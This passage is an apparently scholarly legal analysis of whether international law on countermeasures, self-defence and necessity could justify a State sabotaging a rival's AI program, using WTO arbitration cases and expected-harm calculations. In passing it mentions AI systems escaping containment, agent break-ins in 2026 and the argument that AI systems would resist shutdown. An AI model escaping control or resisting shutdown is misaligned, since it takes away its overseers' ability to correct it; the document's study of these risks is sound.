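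The remedy a court grants at the end of a case is an imperfect guide to how much pressure a State may apply during a breach. By 2010 the Orion mill had been running for more than two years, and the judges could examine evidence of what it had done to the river. Argentina had no such evidence in 2005. Judgments tend to come after it is clear whether a risk has led to harm, whereas a State usually wants to take countermeasures before then. The two also differ in purpose, since satisfaction is meant to make amends for a breach, while a countermeasure is meant to get a government that refuses to comply to do so.

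Provisional measures, which are court orders that protect a party's rights until judgment, are a closer comparison. The Commission says that requesting them has "a function essentially equivalent to that of countermeasures". In 2006, Argentina requested provisional measures to stop construction of the mills. The Court refused because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage, but it warned that Uruguay was building at its own risk. In 2013, the Court also refused a similar request from Nicaragua about the road.

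The Court has granted such orders on the basis of a risk. In March 2011 it ordered Costa Rica and Nicaragua to keep their personnel out of a disputed border area, with a limited exception for protecting the environment, because a confrontation could have led to injuries or deaths. A State could cite this order if it had good evidence that an AI system was about to escape, but not easily if it only objected to where the rival's research might lead in three years.

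Even then, the comparison favours restraint. The 2011 order applied to both governments, preserved the situation until judgment and came from a court that had heard both sides. A State can claim to be doing something similar if it pauses a rival's training run for a week, but not if it deletes the model, because the rival may be unable to restore it if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

### Who is injured when everyone is in danger

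Under the Articles, a State alarmed by a possible catastrophe has a recognised right to take countermeasures only if it is an injured State. Article 42 treats a State as injured if the wrongdoer owed the breached obligation to it individually. If one party breaks a bilateral AI treaty, the other is plainly injured, even if the danger extends to the whole world.

If the obligation was owed to a group of States, or to the international community as a whole, a State must show more than the breach itself. It may show that the breach "specially affects" it, meaning that the breach affects it in a way that distinguishes it from the other States to which the obligation is owed. The Commission's example is pollution of the high seas, which may injure countries whose beaches or fisheries it damages more than it injures other countries.

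A neighbour that shares a power grid with the rival might show that it is specially exposed to an AI system that could disable the grid. But no State is specially exposed to human extinction, so, strangely, the worse the danger is, the harder it is to qualify as injured. A government might argue that it is the rival's main adversary and would be the first victim of a deliberate attack, but a duty of care over accidents does not obviously protect it against such an attack.

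An AI treaty could avoid the problem. Article 42 also treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission mentions disarmament treaties, under which each State gives up weapons only because the rest do too. A treaty that capped the size of training runs might work similarly, since a party that secretly exceeded the cap would destroy the others' reason for keeping to it. However, the Commission wanted this category to be narrow, and filing a report late would hardly undermine the whole treaty.

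States that are not injured still have some rights under Article 48. If the breached obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to, or is owed to the international community as a whole, they may demand that the wrongdoer stop and give assurances that it will not repeat the wrong. They may also demand reparation on behalf of the injured State or the people the obligation protects. Article 48 does not mention countermeasures. Article 54 only preserves whatever right such States may have to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid deciding whether those measures include countermeasures.

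The Commission had found some practice, but not enough to establish a right. The United States banned trade with Uganda in 1978 over genocide, and Western countries suspended air agreements with Poland and the Soviet Union after Poland imposed martial law in 1981. In 1998 Britain stopped Yugoslav flights without the year's notice its treaty required. It said that President Milosevic's government had forfeited its right to notice on "moral and political grounds" because of his human rights record, a justification that falls short of claiming a legal right. These States were also reacting to abuses that they said had already occurred, so their conduct offers little support for countermeasures against risk alone.

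The war in Ukraine has revived the argument over whether uninjured States may take countermeasures. The European Union considered confiscating Russian central bank assets to pay for reparations, but eventually chose a different approach. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, concludes that customary law does not yet permit such countermeasures. She acknowledges that scholars such as Dawidowicz and Tams disagree, but says that governments usually present their sanctions as policy and avoid justifying them legally, so there is too little evidence that they believe the law permits these measures.

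Even if uninjured States do have the right, it is unclear how to apply Article 51 to them. If only the acting State's own injury counts, every countermeasure looks excessive, because that State has suffered none. If the injury to everybody the obligation protects counts, a risk to humanity could justify an enormous response by a single government. Stern suggests a solution in which all States could claim a legal injury when someone breaches an obligation owed to the whole international community, but could not take countermeasures on the basis of that injury. They could demand that the rival stop, but would not each gain a right to sabotage it.

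### Many modest responses

When several States are injured, each can respond separately, and together they may do far more harm than any of them intended. Suppose a State misses a safety assessment required by an AI treaty, and ten other parties each respond by cutting off a tenth of its foreign computing. Each measure looks modest, but together they cut off all of the State's foreign computing.

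The Articles deal with a similar problem for compensation. Under Article 46, each injured State may bring its own claim, but the International Law Commission says that each can recover only for the damage it suffered and expects them to avoid claiming twice for the same damage. After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, Israel, Britain and the United States coordinated their claims partly for this reason. The pressure from countermeasures is harder to divide than money, and no article limits the combined effect of countermeasures by different States.

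The Commission's draft of 2000 would have required States taking countermeasures over the same wrong to cooperate in meeting the legal conditions, but the Commission dropped this requirement when it replaced the draft article with the present Article 54. Some of the idea survives in the general rule of proportionality, because a measure's effects depend on what the target has already lost. Cutting off a tenth of the rival's computing is mild if the other nine tenths remain, but may be crippling if the rest is already gone. A State that can see what others have done should therefore take it into account. But it would be unfair to condemn the first State to act because nine others followed, since each State is responsible only for its own conduct.

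Covert action makes this much harder. Two intelligence services might each disable what they believe is one of several backup cooling systems and together destroy the datacenter. Neither could have allowed for an operation it did not know about. If they had planned it together, the target could hold each responsible for the whole operation under the Commission's reading of Article 47, and a tribunal would have good reason to compare the entire loss with the injury.

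## Putting a size on uncertain harm

After settling what counts as injury, a lawyer must still decide how large it is. Courts tend to avoid figures, as they did in the Danube and Air Services cases, but WTO arbitrators have to name an amount.

A WTO member that loses a case gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it misses the deadline, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions, usually by putting high tariffs on some of the loser's goods. The suspension must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", so it must match the trade benefits the winner is losing. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators decide it, and their decision is final.

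WTO arbitrators have had to estimate what would have happened without a breach and decide how much guesswork to accept. A State that fears an AI catastrophe would face the same problem on a much larger scale. The arbitrators' decisions do not bind a tribunal applying Article 51. The trade rules are also worded differently and require a State to get permission before it retaliates.

### Beef that nobody sold

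The European Communities (EC), now part of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. The ban broke WTO rules because the EC had not based it on a risk assessment. The EC had until 13 May 1999 to comply but did not lift the ban by then. The United States asked to suspend concessions on $202 million of trade a year. The EC put the American loss at no more than about $53 million.

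In the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), three arbitrators compared actual American exports with a "counterfactual", the exports they would have expected if the EC had lifted the ban on the deadline. They accepted that an answer about future events could only be "a reasoned estimate".

The arbitrators had considerable evidence for high-quality beef. The EC admitted 11,500 tonnes a year from the United States and Canada at a reduced tariff. The arbitrators assumed that exporters would fill this quota, gave the United States 92 per cent of it on the basis of past exports, and accepted a price of $5,342 a tonne. From the resulting $56.5 million they subtracted the $23.9 million of hormone-free beef that they expected Americans to sell despite the ban, which left $32.7 million. Edible offal had no quota, so they started from exports before the ban and reduced them by 18.4 per cent because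 Europeans were eating less offal. After further adjustments they reached $84.1 million for offal and $116.8 million in total.

Some of the inputs were little better than guesses. The EC had recently begun to test every American shipment, and export certificates for May and June 1999 showed that exports had fallen by about 75 per cent for beef and 98 per cent for offal. The arbitrators could not tell whether the fall would last, so they lowered the expected sales by 25 per cent. Spamann (2006) notes in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* that they gave no argument for that number.

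The arbitrators were much stricter about advertising. The United States said that without the ban it would have kept promoting offal in Europe under government-funded programmes, bringing in another $20.1 million a year. The arbitrators counted none of it. Their counterfactual began in May 1999, so they could not assume that the campaigns had continued since 1989. They considered the link between the ban and the lost sales "too remote" and the claim "too speculative" even if the campaigns had resumed in 1999.

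The arbitrators were therefore willing to estimate a loss of uncertain size, but not to count one that the breach might not have caused. As with the advertising claim, it is uncertain whether the breach would cause an AI catastrophe, and the chain of events is longer. A missed safety assessment leads to disaster only if the system is dangerous, the assessment would have revealed this, the rival would have acted on the result, and the danger materialises.

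The choice of counterfactual can matter more than any of the figures. The arbitrators assumed that complying meant lifting the ban, and the EC proposed no alternative. Spamann points out that the EC could also have complied by carrying out a proper risk assessment and keeping the ban, which would have gained American farmers very little. Similarly, a rival that skipped a required assessment could comply by carrying it out and keep its AI system, so the harm from the breach is only the extra danger caused by skipping the assessment. If the assessment would have found nothing, or if the rival could lawfully have ignored it and would have done so, that extra danger is close to zero even if the system is very dangerous.

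The burden of proof also differs, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the hormones case that party was the EC, which was objecting to the retaliation. Under Article 51 it is the State that took the countermeasures, which has to prove that its own response was lawful.

Spamann suspects that WTO arbitrators may have been splitting the difference between the two sides. Halfway between $53 million and $202 million is about $128 million, not far from the $116.8 million they chose. In a later dispute over American payments to domestic producers, the arbitrators needed to know how much of the money the producers would pass on in lower prices. The United States had suggested 25 per cent and its opponents 100 per cent, and the arbitrators took the average. Splitting the difference would be dangerous in an AI case, because a State that fears a catastrophe can name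 almost any figure. If it claims an expected harm of $100 billion and the rival says zero, the midpoint is $50 billion.

### The chilling effect of a law

The closest trade law has come to addressing the harm of living under a threat was in a dispute over an American statute of 1916. USTR's *Statement of Richard Mills Regarding the 1916 Act Arbitration Award* says the Act prohibited imports at prices substantially below their foreign market value if the importer intended to destroy, injure or monopolise an American industry. Violators had to pay triple damages and could go to prison. WTO rulings in 2000 found the Act unlawful.

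The EC had trouble showing what the Act had cost it. No American court had given judgment against a European company under the Act. Some companies had paid to settle claims, but most of the settlements were confidential. The EC also argued that the Act had a "chilling effect" because importers changed their behaviour for fear of being sued. This effect was hard to measure because the law had been in force for more than 80 years.

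The EC proposed to avoid measuring the harm by passing a similar law against American exporters, which would presumably do about as much harm as the original. The arbitrators rejected this proposal in February 2004. According to a summary of their decision by Japan's trade ministry, METI (2004), they objected that the proposed law had no upper limit in quantity or money, and that identical laws may have different effects on trade. They did not accept the American argument that the harm was zero, but they required credible, factual and verifiable information about its size. The EC could count damages awarded in final judgments and sums its companies had to pay in settlements, but not the American law's chilling effect.

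In practice this gave the EC nothing, because there were no judgments and the settlement amounts were secret. Spamann calls the ruling a low point in WTO case law. He objects mainly that one can know two effects are equal without knowing how large either is.

Howse and Staiger, in *United States*, a legal and economic commentary on the decision, object for a different reason. They argue that the gravity of the breach also matters under the general law of countermeasures, so economic loss need not always limit the response. They think the 1916 Act was a particularly good case for letting the injured party suspend the same obligation that was breached, because the economic effects on both sides were so speculative. Even so, Spamann reports that they thought it prudent to leave the chilling effect out of the calculation.

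The ruling is discouraging for a State exposed to a rival's untested AI system. If importers really were holding back, the chilling effect was already harming European companies, whereas the catastrophe has not happened. Howse and Staiger's criticism offers some help, but mainly for responses that match the breach. A State that answers withheld safety data by withholding its own need not estimate any catastrophe. But if the rival skips safety tests, the matching response is to skip one's own, which leaves two untested systems. Sabotage matches neither breach, so the criticism offers little help in justifying it.

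Howse and Staiger also raise another way to recognise a punitive response, which is to compare what the wrongdoer loses from the response with what it gained from the breach, instead of with what the victim lost. A rival that skips a three-month assessment has gained up to three months, and a tribunal could compare a forced delay with that head start without predicting a disaster. This is attractive for AI because the head start is far easier to estimate than the danger. But Article 51 refers to the injury, not the wrongdoer's gain, and a State that had to delay its program could lose much more than it had gained.

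### Lost profits

Outside trade law, speculative loss comes up mostly when a State has ruined a business. Article 36 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows compensation for lost profits insofar as the claimant has established them. According to the Commission's commentary in *Reparation for Injury*, tribunals award lost profits less often than accrued losses, and they are reluctant to compensate claims with "inherently speculative elements". Profits projected further into the future are more vulnerable to commercial and political risks.

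Claimants who recover lost profits usually have a contract or a long history of dealings. In the Asian Agricultural Products case, a new business lost its claim for such profits because it had no record of earnings. The body that handled claims against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait wanted valuations to focus on "past performance rather than on forecasts and projections into the future". The International Law Commission also quotes the American lawyer Marjorie Whiteman, who wrote in 1943 that the anticipated profits must have been "probable and not merely possible".

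Tribunals sometimes use probabilities to value uncertain losses. The discounted cash flow method calculates what future income is worth today and can allow for the risk that some of it never arrives. Panels on the Iraq claims generally required construction companies to allow for a project's risks when calculating lost profits. But a company first had to show that it would probably have made a profit, and the risks reduced the amount only after it had done so. A company with one chance in a thousand of winning a billion-dollar contract would probably receive nothing, rather than $1 million.

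If a tribunal treated a feared catastrophe the way it treats uncertain profits, it would disregard a risk of 0.1 per cent, a risk of 10 per cent and perhaps even one of 40 per cent. That is hard to defend when millions of lives are at stake. The rule on profits was not designed for such cases. A company denied compensation for an unlikely profit suffers a limited injustice. An award of damages is also final, whereas a countermeasure is supposed to be temporary, so a State could reasonably argue that a countermeasure requires less certainty. It would have to find authority for that argument outside Article 36.

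### Multiplying probability by loss

Several American scholars, writing about the use of force rather than countermeasures, have proposed a method that does not require the harm to be probable. John Yoo, a law professor who had worked in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush, argued in *Using Force* (2004) that a State's right to strike first should depend on the expected harm of an attack (its probability multiplied by its magnitude), and not just on how soon it would come. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, in *Optimal War and Jus ad Bellum* (2005), used an economic model of the decision to attack a dangerous State and concluded that pre-emptive force might be justified under certain conditions.

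American courts have long used similar reasoning about negligence. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay after a barge broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

To apply the method to AI sabotage, one needs four quantities:

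- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- p is the probability that it happens if nobody interferes with the program.
- d is the amount by which the sabotage reduces that probability.
- C is the damage the sabotage does to the target and to others.

The expected harm is p × L, and the expected benefit of the sabotage is d × L.

The figures in this example are invented. Let the loss L be $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and let its probability p be 0.1 per cent. The expected harm is then $100 billion. Sabotage that removes a tenth of the risk lowers the probability to 0.09 per cent, so the reduction d is 0.01 percentage points and the benefit is $10 billion. If the sabotage disables a datacenter and does $5 billion of damage, it seems worthwhile.

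Whether the sabotage is proportionate depends on p. In every row of this table, the sabotage still removes a tenth of the risk and does $5 billion of damage.

| p | Expected harm (p × L) | Benefit (d × L) | Damage below expected harm? | Damage below benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | No | No |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
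| 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | $5 trillion | $500 billion | Yes | Yes |

Comparing C with p × L resembles a test of commensurability, because it weighs the harm the response causes against the harm the State is responding to. Comparing C with d × L tests whether the sabotage prevents more harm than it causes. At a probability of 0.01 per cent the two tests give different results, because the damage from the sabotage is half the expected harm but five times the expected harm it prevents.

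They can disagree only in that direction, because sabotage cannot remove more risk than there is. So d is never larger than p, and useful sabotage must also do less damage than the expected harm. This is a serious problem for reading the method into Article 51. If "injury" meant the whole expected harm, proportionality would restrain States that miscalculated or ignored the damage to others, but never a State that acted only when sabotage did more good than harm overall. Yet the Commission meant proportionality to limit even measures that serve their purpose.

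One can avoid this difficulty by counting only the danger that the breach added. Suppose a proper safety assessment would have reduced p from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent. The breach then accounts for $20 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm. Sabotage that destroyed the whole program at a cost of $50 billion would have a net benefit, because it would remove all of the expected harm, but it would do more than twice the harm attributable to the breach. This version is closer to the WTO method, and it seems to be the only one in which proportionality can rule out a measure that has a net benefit. It also requires someone to estimate how much an assessment that was never carried out would have reduced the risk.

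### When the rival hits back

The example leaves out escalation. Suppose the $5 billion sabotage has a 1 per cent chance of starting a wider conflict that would cost $2 trillion. This raises its expected cost to $25 billion, so the sabotage is worthwhile only if p is above 0.25 per cent, rather than 0.05 per cent. With p at 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit is $10 billion, and even a 1 in 400 chance of such a conflict would cancel the net benefit.

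The figure for d is also optimistic. If the rival responds by hiding its work, rushing, and dropping safety tests, the sabotage may increase the probability of a catastrophe, in which case it would not be useful however large L is.

It is less clear whether the risk of escalation belongs in the comparison under Article 51. A wider conflict would depend partly on what the target chose to do, and some of the losses would fall on the acting State itself. The acting State would therefore argue that the conflict and its losses are not effects of its countermeasure. But a tribunal could hold it responsible for foreseeable retaliation, much as the Naulilaa arbitrators held Germany responsible for the uprising, at least where the retaliation harmed third countries.

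### A loss without an upper limit

With a large enough L, the method justifies almost anything, and $100 trillion is a low figure for human extinction. Valuing each of the world's roughly 8 billion people at $1 million, much less than American regulators use, gives an L of $8 quadrillion before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million risk then has an expected harm of $8 billion, more than the damage from the sabotage in the example. Nobody knows how to tell a one-in-a-million risk of this kind from a one-in-a-billion risk.

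A defender of the method could reply that enormous losses appear on both sides of the comparison, because sabotage between nuclear powers could also end in catastrophe and the calculation has to include that risk. The risk is a good reason for governments to be careful, but including it makes the method worse as a legal test. The outcome would depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and a tribunal would have no way to find out.

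### Whose probability?

Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by more than a factor of ten. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, debated the risks with specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. The two groups' estimates barely converged over months of debate.

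Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 per cent. When the question specified that the cause would be a human failure to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question influenced the answers.

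Experts may disagree partly because many of them have apparently never considered one of the main arguments for a high estimate. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. We can't tell from this whether the argument is right.

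These estimates cover AI development as a whole, usually over decades, whereas p in the formula is the risk from one rival's program. The tournament and the larger survey also predate the AI agents of 2026 and their break-ins. Suppose, as a pure guess, that a particular program carries a twentieth of the total risk. The superforecasters' estimate then gives a p of 0.019 per cent, and the researchers' 5 per cent gives 0.25 per cent. In the invented example, sabotage is useful only at the higher figure, and even then it just breaks even once the chance of escalation is included. A government that wanted to go ahead could therefore pick the experts whose estimates supported sabotage.

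The best reply is that a tribunal that refuses to estimate p, and ignores every harm that is not probable, in effect treats a 10 per cent chance of disaster as zero. Almost any informed guess would be better. A State also does not always need a precise figure. Leaving escalation aside, an interruption that does $5 million of damage and removes a thousandth of the risk is useful on both the 0.019 and the 0.25 per cent estimates. The method may therefore give reasonably firm support to mild measures, but its support for destroying a datacenter depends on whose estimate is used.

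The evidence is better for smaller harms. Investigators can use records of the 2026 break-ins to estimate how often similar ones will happen and what they will cost. This resembles the preference for past earnings as evidence in claims for lost profits. But a record of break-ins at websites and technology companies is a poor guide to the probability that an AI system will kill millions of people.

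### The same sum in reverse

The target can make the same calculation. It may think that the acting State's laboratories carry a 0.1 per cent risk, or that a government willing to sabotage its rivals intends to dominate them. Both governments could then conclude, using the same L and a similar p, that sabotage was worth the damage. Requiring a prior wrong removes some of this symmetry, but not if both States have neglected their duties to test and supervise AI.

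The target would also want to count the benefits its program might produce. If its system had a 1 per cent chance of producing $20 trillion of medical and scientific advances, destroying it would forfeit an expected $200 billion, twice the expected harm in the original example. If the acting State counts improbable disasters, it has no principled reason to leave out improbable benefits. It could fairly object that sabotage usually delays such benefits instead of preventing them, or that somebody else would make the same discoveries, but these objections affect only the size of the benefits.

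### Caps and thresholds

A limit on L, or a minimum standard of evidence for p, would make these calculations harder to abuse. L could include only the acting State's own losses, for instance, or only kinds of harm that have happened before. The standard for p could require the credible, factual and verifiable information that the arbitrators demanded in the 1916 Act case, or exclude any risk below a fixed percentage.

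Article 51 provides no basis for a cap or a threshold. Neither its text nor the Commission's commentary, in the United Nations volume, sets a maximum loss or a minimum probability. A tribunal could fairly easily adopt a demanding standard of evidence, since it has to decide what it believes in any case. But if it declared that no injury could exceed a certain number of dollars, it would be making new law. Governments could agree on such limits in a treaty.

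The limits would also be difficult to set. A standard of evidence strict enough to exclude guesswork would probably exclude an AI catastrophe, because nothing like it has happened. A looser standard would bring back the dispute over surveys and forecasts. A cap on L would stop the most extreme claims, but it would also treat a disaster that killed everybody as no worse than one that reached the cap. The main reason for using expected harm was to take the size of the disaster seriously.

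A State that wanted to rely on expected harm today would be wise to write down its estimate, and the evidence for it, before acting. A tribunal could then examine what the government knew and whether it had considered escalation and the chance that it was wrong. A figure that the government first produced in its defence, after the sabotage, would probably fare no better than the American claim about advertising offal.

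## How self-defence, necessity and a proposed AI treaty deal with future harm

Some rules of international law let a State act before it is harmed. A State may defend itself against an attack that is about to begin, and it may plead necessity when a peril threatens one of its essential interests. Both rules have strict conditions that would be hard to meet in the case of a feared AI catastrophe. Governments could agree on easier conditions in a treaty, and a group of researchers published a draft of one in November 2025.

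### How early self-defence can begin

The UN Charter preserves a State's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally and think a State must wait until it is attacked. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, describes this as a minority view. Many governments and lawyers accept that a State may stop an attack that is about to happen.

The usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed on American territory in 1837 because it was carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

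Lawyers use several terms for self-defence before an attack and do not always define them the same way. Deeks distinguishes three kinds by how close and how certain the attack is.

| Term | What the State wants to stop | An example that lawyers discuss | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | An attack that is about to begin | Israel's strike on Egypt's air force in 1967, after Egypt massed its forces on the border | Little criticism at the UN |
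| Pre-emptive | A definite course of action that will probably soon become an attack | Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 | Almost no comment |
| Preventive | A serious threat that might become an attack at some unknown time | Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council |

A State that fears domination by a rival with superintelligence is usually considering preventive action. It does not know when the rival will have such a system or whether the rival would use it to attack. Few lawyers think a State may use preventive force on its own authority, although the Security Council can authorise it.

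The alarmed State would therefore try to present its case as pre-emptive. Supporters of pre-emption say that a State may act when it has its last chance to defend itself effectively. This fits the argument that nobody could resist a superintelligence once it existed. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood has argued that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional attack would not, because the victim could do nothing to protect its population once the attack had begun. Other scholars would have States weigh the threat's size and probability, which comes close to the expected-harm formula.

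But even these lawyers want evidence that the other side has the capacity and intent to attack, and that the attack is near. A training run shows at most that a rival may soon have the capacity. Self-defence also requires an armed attack, and an AI system's accidental escape from its developers is not one, however many people the system might kill. Self-defence therefore fits the fear that a rival will use AI to dominate others better than the fear that developers will lose control of it. The reverse is true of the duty to prevent cross-border harm, which might cover an escaped system but not one that remains under its developers' control.

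### Osirak, Syria and Iran

When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the Security Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. Other governments did not believe Iraq's nuclear programme had become a definite threat. Iraq was building its facilities openly and had let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit them.

By contrast, governments said almost nothing about the strike on Syria's reactor, although it hardly met Webster's standard, since Syria was still some time away from producing material for a bomb. Syria had built the reactor in secret, probably with North Korean help, and the CIA later released a 12-minute video to show what the building was for. Deeks suggests that States may have become more tolerant of pre-emption against weapons of mass destruction, but she warns that a single example cannot prove it. Syria was also unpopular, and governments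 may keep quiet about a raid without thinking it lawful.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 drew much more comment. On 12 June the IAEA found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. American intelligence agencies had reported earlier that year that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium within days, but was at least a year from fitting it into a missile warhead and had not decided to build a weapon.

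Israel told the Security Council that it had attacked in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The United States justified its strikes as collective defence of Israel. At a Council meeting on 22 June, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were legal, and only Israel clearly supported them. Several Western governments had been more sympathetic to the Israeli attack, and France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

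Lawyers were divided too. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame Law School said that pre-emptive strikes are illegal unless the Security Council authorises them. A group of international law scholars called the attacks illegal in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog. But the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argued that Israel had responded lawfully to an imminent Iranian attack.

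Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* defended Israel on a narrower ground. It agreed with Marko Milanovic, a critic of the strikes, that preventive self-defence is unlawful, and said that Iran's nuclear violations did not change this. But it argued that the strikes escalated a war that already existed because of Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and the continuing attacks by armed groups that Iran supported.

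The legal defence of Israel's bombing of Iran would be hard to apply to an AI race. Even lawyers who thought Israel could act on a future nuclear threat often relied on missiles that Iran or its allies had already fired. Two States that are only racing to build superintelligence have no such history of attacks. Iran had also probably broken a treaty, which might have entitled an injured State to take countermeasures but did not by itself justify bombing.

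### Proportionate to an attack

Self-defence must be proportionate, and lawyers commonly measure this against what is needed to halt and repel the attack, not against the damage the attack has done. A State that has lost one border post to an invading army may therefore use far more force than it takes to destroy one post. This test resembles the compliance test for countermeasures that some governments wanted and the Commission rejected. The armed attack limits what the test allows, because the defender has to show how its force helps to stop that attack.

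Lawyers disagree about whether the defender may go further and use force to prevent later attacks. Deeks points out that even after a completed attack, force is necessary only if the attacker may strike again, so the defender always has to make some prediction. But a completed attack has at least shown that the attacker is willing to strike. If nothing has happened yet, the defender has to predict the attack before it can measure a response against it.

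Whether Israel's operation against Iran looks proportionate depends heavily on the harm it is compared with. Milanovic compared it with occasional missiles from Iran's allies, and could not see how those missiles made it proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill the military leadership. Compared with a nuclear attack on Israel, almost any conventional strike would look proportionate. The same problem arises with sabotage, which could be measured against either a missed safety assessment or the end of humanity.

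Just Security took a middle position, arguing that a State already defending itself may respond to a sharp increase in future danger before the enemy escalates, but that a State starting a new conflict does not have the same freedom. This gives some support for considering future danger in addition to a wrong that has already occurred, but not in place of one.

The essay also denied that a State must be likely to succeed before it may defend itself. Poland had the right to resist Germany in 1939 even though it was certain to lose. This makes sense for a State under attack, but it is less convincing when force is justified only by the future danger it would remove. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the strikes on Iran had cut off inspectors' access and the IAEA could not account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack on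 an AI program could similarly end cooperation with inspectors and leave other States knowing less about what the rival is building.

### Necessity and a distant peril

The plea of necessity seems more promising, because it requires neither an armed attack nor any earlier wrong by the other State. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes it as a defence for breaking an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". Article 25 requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the States to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A State cannot use the plea if it helped to cause the situation or if the obligation itself rules the plea out.

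Necessity always concerns harm that has not fully occurred. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas because the season was about to begin and it feared for the herd's survival. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. Britain offered no legal justification, but no State protested. In both cases, the harm was close, and people understood well how it would come about.

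In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity over a more distant and disputed danger. It said it had stopped building the dams to protect its drinking water and the ecology of the Szigetköz. The International Court of Justice accepted that these were essential interests, but held that the uncertainties Hungary raised could not on their own establish a peril. In paragraph 54 it distinguished peril, which evokes the idea of risk, from damage that has already happened. But it said that the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough, and that imminence goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'".

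The Court added, however, that a distant peril may count as imminent if a State can establish at the relevant time that the peril is "certain and inevitable". An asteroid confirmed to be on course to hit the Earth in 2060 would presumably qualify today.

Hungary could not meet this standard. The danger from the reservoir at Nagymaros depended on how the power plant would operate, which the two States had not settled. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of measurements after construction. The Court did not need to decide whose scientists were right, because the peril was not "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'" when Hungary stopped work.

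### Applying paragraph 54 to AI forecasts

Most forecasts about AI fall well short of this standard. Even Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want to halt the development of superintelligence, say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They also quote estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10 to 25 per cent). They reasonably point out that regulators take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in nuclear power. But it is hard to call a catastrophe inevitable when the people forecasting it think it probably won't happen.

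A government could instead rely on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If that is true, a rival on course to build it creates a peril that meets even the Court's strict wording. But this would be hard to prove because many specialists disagree with the book, and because the danger depends on what the rival does next, much as the danger at Nagymaros depended on how Hungary and Czechoslovakia would run the plant.

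The alarmed State has a better argument if the danger is close. The Court spoke of certainty and inevitability in connection with perils that "appear in the long term". If a rival is about to release a system that has repeatedly broken out of its containment, the alarmed State can argue that the peril is near and that a peril is by definition a risk. The Commission accepts in its commentary that experts may disagree and that some uncertainty does not defeat the plea, but the evidence reasonably available at the time must still clearly establish the peril. A tribunal might accept records of escapes as such evidence, but probably not a survey of researchers' opinions about the coming decades.

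A State that proves a peril must also show that it had no other lawful way to avert it, even one that was more expensive or required cooperation with other States. The Court thought Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam and purified the water for Budapest. A State that fears a rival's AI program could strengthen its own networks, restrict exports of chips, or seek an inspection. It would have to explain why none of these would work. That is easier if a dangerous system is already spreading than if the rival has just begun to train one.

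The requirement not to impair another State's essential interests would also exclude many acts of sabotage. Shutting down one server for an afternoon might be acceptable, but destroying a country's main AI laboratory could damage its economy and its defences. The Commission interprets this condition as requiring that the interest the State protects outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment, and human survival would outweigh any laboratory. But under the wording of Article 25, the act must not "seriously impair" an essential interest, so a tribunal that followed the wording could find the condition unmet without comparing the interests.

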